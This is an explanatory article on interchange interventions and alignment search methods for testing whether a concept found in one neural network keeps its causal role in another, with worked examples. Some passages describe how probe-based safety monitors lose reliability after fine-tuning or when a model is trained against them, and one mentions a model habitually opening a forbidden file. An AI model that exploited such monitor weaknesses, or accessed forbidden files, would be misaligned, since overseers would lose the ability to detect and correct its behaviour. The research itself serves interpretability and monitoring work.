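# Interchange interventions as a test of whether a concept mapped between neural networks keeps its causal role

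## What does it mean for a concept to keep its causal role in another network?

In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs a neural network on one input, replaces one of its internal values with the value the same variable takes on another input, and compares the resulting output with a prediction. If the variable represents the number of objects in a picture, the output should change as though only that number had changed. Researchers use the experiment to check explanations of single networks, and also to check whether a concept found in one network plays the same causal role in another.

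A concept here is any unit of information that one can recognise in different contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. This definition comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals. Some concepts may have no name in any human language. A mapped concept is a variable identified in one network, together with the place in a second network that supposedly carries the same variable.

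### Activations, directions and subspaces

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes on the result. The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps one long vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. This vector has 2,048 entries in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the language models that *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compared. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer can persist through all the later ones, whether or not any of them uses it.

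A direction is a fixed weighting of the neurons. In a layer with two neurons, for example, the strength of a concept might be 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The activations (1, 2) and (3, 0.5) then both give a strength of 2.2, although each neuron's activation is quite different. In general, for a direction φ of length one and an activation vector h, the strength is the projection φᵀh. A subspace consists of all the linear combinations of a few directions. A concept that takes more than one number to specify, such as a position on a map, needs a subspace of two or more dimensions.

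Concepts seldom correspond to single neurons. One explanation is superposition: a network may encode far more concepts than it has neurons, in which case the directions representing them must share neurons and can only be nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and note that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. In the residual stream there is a simpler reason, which is that no operation there treats neurons individually, so the design doesn't favour directions that line up with them. Representing concepts as straight directions is also an approximation, since some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces in activation space.

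Two networks with the same design, trained separately, will generally represent a given concept along different directions. If their designs differ, their activation vectors may not even have the same length. Neuron 700 in one network has no natural counterpart in the other. Transferring a concept between networks therefore requires a map between their coordinate systems and a reason to trust that map.

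### Why anyone needs the map

A concept needs to keep its causal role when people build something that depends on an internal variable and then replace the network. Monitors are the most common case. Some use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. Probes can also be used to train models. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a probe approximates an expensive outside grader, and its score serves as the reward for training a model to correct its own false statements.

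The link between a concept and a particular internal direction is easily broken. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two language models, froze the probes and retested them after routine updates, measuring AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Storing the weights at lower precision lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2 percent of cases, while fine-tuning, which continues training on new data, did so in 43 to 54 percent, depending on the method. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly survived but its direction had changed. Training against an internal direction can have a similar effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that a reward built on such a direction nearly eliminated a model's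 habit of opening a forbidden file, but that the original monitor became less reliable at some points in training, where a refitted probe still scored 0.97 to 0.98.

Fully replacing a model is harder, because the old coordinates no longer exist. Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angular distances to a few hundred shared reference examples, so every model gets the same list of coordinates, whatever its width. Probes trained on one model and applied unchanged to another kept, on average, at least 85 percent of their above-chance performance. On one set of trivia questions, however, AUC fell from 89 to about 73 percent, although a probe trained on the new model could still recover the answer.

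*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early statement of the problem for goals. An agent has a goal defined over the states of its model of the world, then adopts a better model in which those states do not appear. For example, an agent told to hold a temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms, may adopt a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc proposed finding a function φ from new states to old ones and valuing each new state by what it maps to, so that the old utility function U becomes U∘φ. He chose φ so that each action would have matching consequences in the two models and each state would produce matching observations. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that there are five. The computed map sent the new right end to the old one, as common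 sense would. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it was too slow for large models, but its criterion was already causal because it required actions to have matching consequences in the two models.

### Decodable, similar, used

We call the network that supplies a value the sender and the network that takes it in the receiver. People who say a concept has carried over may mean that one can decode it from the receiver's activations, that its representation there resembles the sender's, or that the receiver uses it. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be very weak evidence for another.

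An accurate probe shows that information about a concept can be decoded from a layer, but not whether any later layer uses it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a transformer that infers how expert its conversation partner is. Probes decoded the partner's expertise most easily at layer 8, but altering it there did not change the output. Altering it began to affect the output only near layer 36, where probes found little.

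A concept can also affect a network's output from a location where probes read it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts black shapes on a grid. They copied activations between runs on a picture with two shapes and a picture with one. In the middle layers, copying the activations at a single shape changed the answer to match the picture they came from, although probes recovered the total count poorly there. In the final layers, probes at the shapes were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying had no effect. The network and pictures are toys, but the result rules out a general rule that a concept always affects the answer where probes read it best.

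In a language model, the features that a probe uses to detect a concept can partly overlap with those that affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the model's activations into thousands of candidate features and ranked them once by their weight in the probe and once by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. The top 200 of each list had 22 features in common. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped the answer on 13 percent of statements, against 6 percent for 16 features that only the probe favoured and 1 percent for 16 random ones. Ranking features on half the data and testing on the rest narrowed the gap between shared and probe-only features to about 12 against 8.5 percent. The probe-only features therefore had some influence on the answer,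 but less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

How much a concept's causal role matters depends on how the concept is used. A monitor that only flags the concept may need no more than decodability, as Barez and colleagues accept. But if a reward is based on a variable that does not drive the behaviour, training may change the variable's measured value without changing the behaviour.

Claims of resemblance usually rest on correlational similarity measures. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience, runs the same N inputs through both networks and builds an N-by-N table for each, S and S′, of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. The score is the correlation between the two tables, so the networks need not share coordinates. Centred kernel alignment, from Kornblith and colleagues, compares similar tables.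 In its usual linear form, with the average activation subtracted beforehand, it is Σ SᵢⱼS′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ Sᵢⱼ² · Σ S′ᵢⱼ²), which runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if either network's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. Both scores combine everything in a layer, so a concept that takes up one direction in thousands and accounts for little of the variation can be absent from one network with little effect on the score. Neither score takes into account what the rest of the network does with the activations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, warn that similar representations can lead to different outputs, and different representations to similar outputs. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies have found such evidence for convergence between networks to be fragile.

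Model stitching comes closer to testing use, because the receiver's later layers have to work with the sender's representations. A small trainable joining layer connects the sender's early layers to the receiver's later layers, and all the original weights stay frozen. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver alone, researchers call the pair stitchable. The result can depend on how they train the joining layer. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two large image models after their second layer and got 25 percent accuracy when they trained the joining layer on the task alone. Training it first to reproduce the receiver's final features, and only then on the task, gave 52 percent. Stitching also measures performance on the whole task, not the role of any particular concept, and a joining layer with enough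 capacity can do part of the task itself.

### Interventions and causal role

Whether a system uses a piece of information is a question of cause and effect, and the usual way to answer it is to change something and see what happens. In a heating system, for example, when the room falls below the chosen temperature, a relay closes, the boiler fires and a small lamp on the wall comes on. The relay and the lamp carry the same information, and either one predicts the boiler perfectly, so watching the system in normal operation cannot tell their roles apart. But lighting the lamp from a battery leaves the boiler off, whereas closing the relay by hand fires it even in a warm room.

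In causal modelling, the temperature, relay, boiler and lamp are variables, and each has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from other variables. One variable is a parent of another if changing it, with everything else fixed, can change the other. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, apply this vocabulary to neural networks, where the activations are the variables and the weights fix the mechanisms. They point out that experimenters can measure and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy. But concepts share neurons, so overwriting whole neurons to change one concept would disturb the others. The theory therefore has to allow interventions on a quantity that many neurons hold jointly.

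A variable's causal role consists of what sets its value and how that value affects later computation and the output. In the thermostat's relay, the comparison between the room temperature and the chosen temperature sets the value, and that value determines whether the boiler fires.

Suppose the owner installs a digital thermostat, and an engineer claims that a certain signal inside it has the old relay's role. For this to be true, the signal must come on when the room is colder than the setting, and forcing it on must fire the boiler. A signal that only drives the display doesn't have the relay's role, because it comes on at the right times but forcing it on doesn't fire the boiler. Neither does an emergency override, which fires the boiler when forced on but doesn't respond to the temperature.

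A mapped concept must meet the same two conditions. On ordinary inputs, the receiver must itself compute the value at the mapped location that corresponds to the sender's. When an experimenter replaces that value, for instance with one read from the sender on another input, the receiver's output must change as the concept's role predicts, and anything that doesn't depend on the concept must stay the same. The layer, neurons and direction that encode the concept may differ between the two networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish networks that converge on the same algorithm from networks that converge on the same internal code, and find less support for convergence on a shared code. For a concept to keep its causal role, the networks need to share only the part of the algorithm that involves the concept.

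A map to Huang and Chang's counting network could go wrong by placing another network's count on the shapes in the final layers. Probes would find the count there, but writing in a new count would not change the network's behaviour. This null result would be evidence against the mapped location, but the receiver may still use the concept elsewhere. Networks often hold the same information in several places, and another copy can preserve the behaviour when an experimenter alters one.

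## How does swapping internal values test a concept inside one network?

Before swapping anything, researchers must write down what they think the concept does as a high-level causal model, a small program whose variables stand for the steps of the supposed computation. For example, they may suspect that a network that adds three numbers, x1, x2 and x3, adds the first two and then the third. The high-level model then has an intermediate variable S = x1 + x2 and an output S + x3. A network that computed x2 + x3 first would give the same answer to every sum, so the network's ordinary outputs can't show which numbers it adds first.

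The experimenter then chooses a site, the part of the network that may hold the variable. It can be a group of neurons, a subspace of a layer or, in a language model, the residual stream at one token. The experimenter runs the network on the source input and records the value at the site, then runs it on the base input, replaces the value at the site with the recorded one and lets the later layers continue. The experimenter makes the same swap in the high-level model, setting S to its value on the source input and taking everything else from the base input. The high-level model's result is the counterfactual output, which the experimenter can calculate without running the network.

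Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6), whose sums are 6 and 15. If the swap replaces only the sum of the first two numbers with its source value, the answer should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that outputs 12 after the swap has combined the first two numbers of the source input with the third number of the base input.

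Interchange interventions are also known as activation patching, which Huang and Chang used when they copied activations between pictures of shapes. The high-level model adds an exact prediction for every pair of inputs, so the experimenter learns whether the output changed in the right way and not merely whether it changed. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that when the new value comes from a real run, the source input and the high-level model together determine what it stands for, which would not be true of an arbitrary number.

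### A network that adds

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let S = x1 + x2 as before, and let T = x3. The neurons hold

h1 = 0.6S − 0.8T and h2 = 0.8S + 0.6T,

and the output is −0.2h1 + 1.4h2, which simplifies to S + T. Each neuron mixes the two quantities.

Suppose the base input is (1, 1, 4), so S = 2 and T = 4. The neurons hold −2 and 4, and the output is 6. Suppose the source input is (2, 3, 2), so S = 5 and T = 2. The neurons hold 1.4 and 5.2, and the output is 7. If we replace only S in the base run with its source value, the high-level model predicts an output of 5 + 4 = 9.

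| What the experimenter copies from the source run | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 4) | 6 |
| Neuron 1 | (1.4, 4) | 5.32 |
| Neuron 2 | (−2, 5.2) | 7.68 |
| Both neurons | (1.4, 5.2) | 7 |
| The strength along (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.2, 6.4) | 9 |

Copying either neuron alone fails because it brings part of T along with part of S. Copying both replaces the whole internal state, so the network gives the source's answer. Swapping the strength along the direction (0.6, 0.8) works because that strength, 0.6h1 + 0.8h2, equals S exactly. It is 2 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the swap raises it by 3. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the base neurons gives (−0.2, 6.4), and the output is 0.04 + 8.96 = 9. The strength along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), which carries T, stays at 4.

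An experimenter who tried only single neurons would have wrongly concluded that this network never computes S. A failed swap is evidence against the particular site tested, as it was in the counting network. A successful swap can also be evidence against rival hypotheses. For example, if the direction (0.6, 0.8) carried only x1, the swap should have produced 2 + 1 + 4 = 7.

A single success proves little, because copying the strength along a different direction, roughly (0.43, 0.90), also gives exactly 9 on this pair of inputs. A second source input, (0, 2, 9), distinguishes the two directions. Its S is 2, as in the base input, so the output should stay at 6. Copying along (0.6, 0.8) leaves it at 6, while copying along the other direction changes it to about 7.15, because that direction also picks up some of T. A good set of pairs therefore includes some where the concept differs and some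 where only other things differ.

### Scoring the match

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as predicted. For a set D of pairs, each with a base input b and a source input s, let L(b, s) be the network's output after the swap and H(b, s) the high-level model's output after the corresponding swap. Then

IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[L(b, s) = H(b, s)],

where |D| is the number of pairs, the sum runs over all of them, and 1[…] equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they do not. If the base and source inputs are always identical, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network really does.

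The choice of input pairs affects the score. When a task has two equally common answers, copying from a useless site will agree with the prediction about half the time, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. If the high-level model predicts no change for most pairs, a useless site can score much higher. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call a pair "impactful" when the high-level model predicts a different output after the swap, and these are the pairs that show whether a site matters.

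The theory behind the score is causal abstraction, the relation between a network and a high-level model that respond to matching interventions in matching ways. The current definitions come from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the published version of their 2023 theory paper. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of network variables and provides a function that translates the group's values into the variable's values. It may leave some network variables unassigned. From these pieces one obtains a function τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model, and a function ω, which translates an intervention on the network into one on the high-level model. The high-level model H is an exact abstraction of the network L under this alignment if

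τ(L_i) = H_ω(i) for every intervention i that ω covers.

Here L_i is the state the network reaches under intervention i. The equation holds if intervening on the network and translating the resulting state gives the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model.

The groups of network variables cannot overlap, so the definition does not apply directly when each neuron carries both S and T. The theory therefore first transforms the activations with an invertible function, here a rotation, which loses no information and only changes the coordinates used to describe the network. In the adding network, the new coordinates are S and T. Copying the first coordinate always gives the source's S plus the base's T, so the match is exact for every pair.

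At a site in the middle of a network, the activation an input produces translates to the value the high-level model computes on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activation but different high-level values, the abstraction fails. An activation that no input produces has no translation, so the definition does not cover interventions that set the site to that activation.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for which they could check every case. It receives four shapes, each a circle, triangle or square, and outputs "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The high-level model has one true-or-false variable for each of these two pairs, recording whether its shapes match. There are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two, and the network matched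 the high-level model on all of them. In one case the base was (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source was (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Both inputs give the answer "false", but copying either variable from the source into the base makes the two variables equal, so the answer should become "true".

Trained networks rarely match so well, and they usually have far too many inputs to test. The approximate version of the definition therefore needs a function Sim that scores how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution P over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, that summarises the scores. H is an η-approximate abstraction of L if

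Stat_{i∼P}[Sim(τ(L_i), H_ω(i))] > η

for a chosen cutoff η. IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. This makes it weaker than the exact condition in two ways. It ignores intermediate variables, which exact abstraction requires to match too, and it averages over cases, so a few complete failures barely lower it. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed a measure based on the largest error instead, which a single bad case can dominate.

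### Learning the direction

The direction (0.6, 0.8) was easy to find because the adding network's weights were known and simple. In a trained network, researchers have to search for the right direction. Early studies tried groups of neurons one after another, which is slow and could never succeed in a network like the adding one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions by gradient descent, adjusting them in small steps that reduce an error.

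DAS uses an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates (and may reflect) the activations without changing lengths or angles, and whose transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation. A mask M then selects k of the rotated coordinates. It is a diagonal matrix with ones for the selected coordinates and zeros elsewhere. If h_b and h_s are the activations in the base and source runs, and I is the identity matrix, the swap produces

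h′ = Rᵀ(M R h_s + (I − M) R h_b).

In the adding network, R has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and M selects the first coordinate. Rotation turns the base activations into (2, 4) and the source activations into (5, 2). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (5, 4), and rotating back gives (−0.2, 6.4), as before.

Training starts from an arbitrary rotation R. At each step, DAS takes a batch of base and source pairs, and the high-level model provides the counterfactual output for each pair as a label. DAS performs the swap with the current R, runs the rest of the network and measures how far the output is from the label, usually with cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. The gradient of this loss passes back through the later layers and updates only R. Because the network's weights and the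 high-level model stay frozen, DAS can look for where the network already represents a variable but cannot train the network to compute one.

Only the selected coordinates affect the result, so experimenters don't need to learn the whole rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study of how a Llama language model calculates with cyclic concepts, learned only the k directions that span the subspace. The experimenter still has to choose k. If k is too small, the swap can miss part of the concept, and if it is too large, the swap can copy other variables too, as copying both neurons did in the adding network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS needs a manual search over k, while a variant called Boundless DAS learns the size of the subspace.

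Because R is restricted to rotations, the test can fail even when the network uses the concept. If the adding network had encoded S and T along directions that were not perpendicular, no single direction would have passed the test on every pair. Geiger, Wu and colleagues point out that a variable lying along a curved surface could also lead to imperfect scores, and that an invertible nonlinear map might do better. But more flexible maps are easier to fit to a network that does not use the concept.

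Even a rotation can overfit its training pairs. In the adding network, a search using only the first pair could have settled on (0.43, 0.90), where the loss on that pair is zero. Experimenters therefore train R on one set of swaps and measure IIA on a held-out set. They can extend the same procedure to two networks by learning a rotation for each.

### The founding experiments

In a 2021 study that came before DAS, Geiger and colleagues swapped whole activation vectors at single tokens. The task was natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with quantifiers and negations, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". A program produced the correct labels by comparing matching words, then the phrases containing them, then the whole sentences, which gave the researchers a natural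 high-level model. They fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer language model, and trained a BiLSTM, an older recurrent design, from scratch. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but BERT got 88.5 percent of test examples right and the BiLSTM only 46.3 percent.

The researchers suspected that BERT did better because it had learned something like the program's step-by-step comparison. They tested one of the program's variables at a time, such as the relation between the objects of the two sentences (for example, "odd idea" and "idea"). For each variable and candidate site, they took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and tested the swap on all one million ordered pairs.

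They drew a graph with the examples as points and joined two examples if the swap worked in both directions. Rather than report an average, they looked for the largest clique, a group in which every example is joined to every other, containing at least one impactful swap. The high-level model holds without exception within a clique. BERT had sizeable cliques for almost every variable, and the BiLSTM's were much smaller. For the relation between the objects, the best site was in BERT's fourth layer, at the adjective in the first sentence's object. Probes could decode this relation at nearly all the sites, so the swaps narrowed down the location far more.

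The swaps are good evidence that BERT used these intermediate relations on part of the data, but weaker evidence that it discovered them on its own. The training data also included labeled examples of the relations between matching phrases, so BERT learned the intermediate answers directly. Without those extra examples, its test accuracy fell to 54.5 percent.

The 2023 study that introduced DAS began with a simpler problem, hierarchical equality. This is the hand-built network's task with arbitrary objects in place of the three shapes. The correct answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C). Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on 1.92 million examples until it made no mistakes, then trained rotations on 640,000 swaps and kept 19,200 for testing.

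The main hypothesis was that the network computes the two equalities separately before comparing them. In the first layer, learned alignments for this hypothesis reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over neurons reached 0.60. These figures come from the training swaps and are the best of three runs. Replacing the learned directions with the nearest individual neurons gave 0.73, so the brute-force search, which covered only blocks of adjacent neurons, missed at least one better neuron-based alignment. The gap between 0.73 and 1.00 still suggests that the equalities were spread across shared neurons.

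A rival high-level model, which remembers the first object and does all the comparing at the end, solves the task equally well. Its IIA in the first layer was between 0.49 and 0.52, which is chance, so the test separated two explanations that ordinary accuracy could not. The researchers also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16 numbers in the input. In a sufficiently large random network, the search can find directions that happen to steer the output.

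A second task used BERT and pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", with or without a negation. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for negation. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, in layer 9. The researchers then trained a second rotation within the entailment subspace and found a smaller subspace that encoded the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The entailment subspace therefore held a pair of word representations, and the swaps worked because copying both words also copied the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave about 0.5, so there the subspace seemed to hold an abstract relation. Even with a perfect IIA, a site may hold more detailed information from which later layers compute the named variable, rather than the variable itself.

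### Reading scores between chance and perfection

Most results on larger networks fall between these extremes. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z without errors, and tested several hypotheses at every layer with 256-dimensional subspaces. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, they could do this only with the complete sum. In the layers between, the partial sum X + Y scored higher than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z. But the score for X + Y was imperfect, and the researchers concluded that the network holds different quantities for different inputs at the same layer.

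The complete-sum hypothesis scored perfectly at every layer, even those before any adding had taken place. It predicts only that the network will give the source's answer after the swap, so copying all three separate numbers also satisfies it. Because hypotheses that say little about the steps are easy to satisfy, Pîslar and colleagues weigh a hypothesis's IIA against its strength, which they measure by the number of inputs it explains with some intermediate structure.

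An average also hides which inputs a hypothesis fails on. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) returned to the graph of the 2021 study to find those inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task whose answer is (o1 and o2) or o3, with each condition true half the time. They tested whether a site in layer 7 held the final answer and found an IIA of about 0.78. The site could get that score by holding the answer imperfectly or by holding something else.

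To tell these apart, they looked for a large group of inputs in which at least 98 percent of pairs passed the swap in both directions. In nearly all of this group's inputs, "o1 and o2" was false, so the answer equals o3. In most of the remaining inputs, "o1 and o2" was true, so the answer is true whatever o3 is. Swaps within either group mostly worked, while swaps between the groups often failed. This pattern is expected if the site carries only o3. Such a site would give the predicted output unless the source's o3 was false and the two inputs differed on "o1 and o2", which happens in 3/16 of random pairs. Its IIA would therefore be 13/16, or 0.81, close to the score they measured. Li and colleagues then added "o1 and o2" to the high-level model as a separate variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at a later token in the same layer.

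## How is the swap carried out between two networks?

The experimenter runs the sender on the source input and the receiver on the base input, writes a value from the sender's run into the receiver, and then runs the receiver's remaining layers. Because the value is in the sender's coordinates, the experimenter usually has to translate it into the receiver's before writing it in.

The adding network, whose neurons hold 0.6S − 0.8T and 0.8S + 0.6T, can serve as the receiver. The sender can be a second network that solves the same task by holding S in one neuron and T in another, and adds them at the end. On the source input (2, 3, 2) the sender holds (5, 2), and on the base input (1, 1, 4) the receiver holds (−2, 4). Replacing only S with its source value should give an answer of 5 + 4 = 9, but copying the sender's first neuron directly into the receiver's first neuron gives the state (5,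 4) and an output of 4.6.

Researchers can fit a map between the networks before any swaps, learn the map from the swaps, or skip the map and align each network separately with the same high-level model. A high score supports a different claim in each case.

### Fitting the map first

To fit the map before the swap, the experimenter runs both networks on the same inputs and looks for a function F that turns the sender's activations into the receiver's. The experimenter can make F(h_sender) as close as possible to h_receiver on average, or train F as a stitching layer, adjusting it until the receiver's outputs match the sender's. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses maps of the form F(h) = aWh for stitching, where a is a single number and the rows of the matrix W are perpendicular and of length one. Such a map can rotate and rescale the activations, but it can't stretch one direction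 more than another.

If the experimenter already knows the concept's direction in the sender, applying F to it gives a direction in the receiver. For the adding networks, F is the rotation that takes (S, T) to (0.6S − 0.8T, 0.8S + 0.6T). It takes the sender's direction for S, (1, 0), to (0.6, 0.8), which is the correct direction for S in the receiver. The experimenter then replaces the receiver's strength along that direction with the strength read from the sender, and compares the output with 9. Replacing the receiver's whole state with the sender's translated state is a weaker test, as easy to satisfy as the complete-sum hypothesis about GPT-2.

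Because the map is fitted beforehand, without using the swaps, it cannot overfit them the way the DAS rotations did in very wide untrained networks. This makes a high IIA harder to dismiss.

A low IIA is harder to interpret, because either the receiver doesn't use the concept or the map F is bad. Fitting F to the activations gives the most weight to whatever varies most, so if T varied a hundred times as much as S, an F that garbled S would still have a small average error. Fitting F to the outputs avoids this problem, but F can then get the whole task right without carrying S and T across separately.

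### Learning the map from the swaps

In model alignment search (MAS), the method that Grant introduces, the swaps themselves train the map. It learns one alignment map per network, and the maps rotate both networks into shared coordinates in which the concept occupies the same k positions. Let j be the sender and i the receiver. The receiver's new state is

h_new = Qᵢ⁻¹[(I − Dᵢ) Qᵢ h_base + Dⱼ Qⱼ h_source].

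Qᵢ h_base is the receiver's state on the base input in the shared coordinates. Dᵢ is a mask, like the one in DAS, that selects the concept's k positions. Multiplying by I − Dᵢ therefore clears the receiver's old value of the concept and keeps everything else. Qⱼ h_source is the sender's state on the source input in the same coordinates, and Dⱼ keeps only the concept. Adding the two parts gives a complete state, which Qᵢ⁻¹ turns back into activations for the receiver's neurons. If the sender and the receiver are the same network, this is the DAS swap.

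For the adding networks, Qᵢ has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and Qⱼ is the identity matrix because the sender already holds S and T separately.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate the receiver's base state (−2, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Clear its value of S | (0, 4) |
| Rotate the sender's source state (5, 2) | (5, 2) |
| Keep only S | (5, 0) |
| Add the two | (5, 4) |
| Rotate back into the receiver's neurons | (−0.2, 6.4) |
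| Receiver's output | 9 |

The shared state (5, 4) has the same numbers as the failed copy, but here they are the values of S and T. Rotating the state back gives the receiver the neuron values that encode S = 5 and T = 4.

Each Q in Grant's experiments is a rotation multiplied by a single number. If the sender's neurons held 10S and 10T, multiplying by 0.1 would let the two networks exchange values of S.

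The networks don't need to have the same width, since only k numbers pass between them. Let Pᵢ be the matrix whose k columns are the concept's directions in network i. Leaving out the scaling numbers, one can rewrite the swap as

h_new = h_base + Pᵢ(Pⱼᵀ h_source − Pᵢᵀ h_base).

The experimenter reads k strengths from the sender, subtracts the receiver's k strengths, and adds the difference along the receiver's directions. In the example the difference is 3, as in the swap within one network. If the concept has ten directions, P has ten columns in both networks, and its number of rows depends on each network's width. In the longer formula, Dⱼ becomes a rectangular matrix that passes on the k chosen coordinates and drops the rest.

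Training works as in DAS, except that with two networks there are four kinds of swap, from each network to itself and from each to the other. Grant trained on 10,000 sampled swaps and averaged the gradient over batches of all four kinds at every step. The method needs only one rotation per network, whereas stitching needs a separate map for each pair of networks.

### Why the networks also swap with themselves

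Training on swaps within each network is useful even when the aim is to move a concept from one network to another, because without them the map can read a value that the sender never uses.

Grant illustrates this with an imaginary network that sees some objects and must then produce the same number of responses. Its state holds the number of objects seen (z), the number of responses given (y), and their running total (x = z + y). The network stops when y reaches z, and x has no effect on its behaviour. The number of responses still to come is z − y, which also equals 2z − x.

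Suppose the sender has processed six objects and given one response, so 2z − x = 12 − 7 = 5. A map trained only to write into a receiver of the same kind can put this 5 into the receiver's z and set its y to zero. The receiver then gives five responses, as predicted, even though 2z − x depends on x, which the sender does not use.

A swap within the sender shows the problem. In a base run with four objects and one response, z = 4, x = 5 and 2z − x = 3. To raise 2z − x to 5 along its own direction, the swap adds 0.8 to z and subtracts 0.4 from x. The network now has z = 4.8 and y = 1, so it gives about four more responses instead of five. Training on such swaps pushes the rotation away from 2z − x.

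Grant proposed this account after an experiment in which small recurrent networks behaved similarly. Such networks read a sequence one token at a time and carry a fixed-size state from step to step. These ones counted a single type of token that served as both object and response. A map trained and scored in one direction transferred the remaining count between two of them, but MAS did not. Earlier DAS experiments had also found no interchangeable count within them. Grant does not claim to have shown that the trained networks work like the imaginary one.

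### Why the worst direction counts

After training there are four IIA scores, one for each direction, and Grant reports the lowest. If three were 1.00 and the fourth 0.20, the average would be 0.80, which looks like a fair match even though the networks cannot exchange the concept. Grant points out that an alignment can be causally relevant in only one direction, so the highest score would be even more misleading.

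Swaps in different directions also test different parts of a concept's causal role. Writing the sender's value into the receiver tests whether the mapped location affects the receiver's output in the right way. The reverse swap, which writes the receiver's value into the sender, tests whether the receiver computes the concept at that location on ordinary inputs. The digital thermostat's emergency override could pass the first test but would fail the second, because a value read from it would carry no information about the temperature.

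MAS reports the lowest score, which may be stricter than necessary for someone who only wants to write a concept into the receiver. A low score should therefore come with the scores for all four directions, because failing to write into the receiver and failing to read from it have different explanations.

### Aligning each network with the same high-level model

An experimenter can also avoid mapping one network to the other by writing one high-level model and using DAS to align each network with it separately. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether such explanations are unique, uses the label "what-then-where" for this approach, in which researchers choose the algorithm before looking for the activations that carry it out. If both networks reach a high IIA, each has a variable with the hypothesised role.

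Perfect scores in both networks don't guarantee that values can be transferred between them. In a DAS swap, the same network writes and reads the value, so any code works as long as the network uses it consistently. Suppose a different sender holds −S and T, and its later layers subtract the first neuron from the second. Swapping its first neuron between its own runs works every time, so its IIA for S is 1.00, the same as the receiver's. But on the source input, its first neuron holds −5, and writing that into the receiver's coordinate for S gives an output of −5 + 4 = −1 instead of the correct 9.

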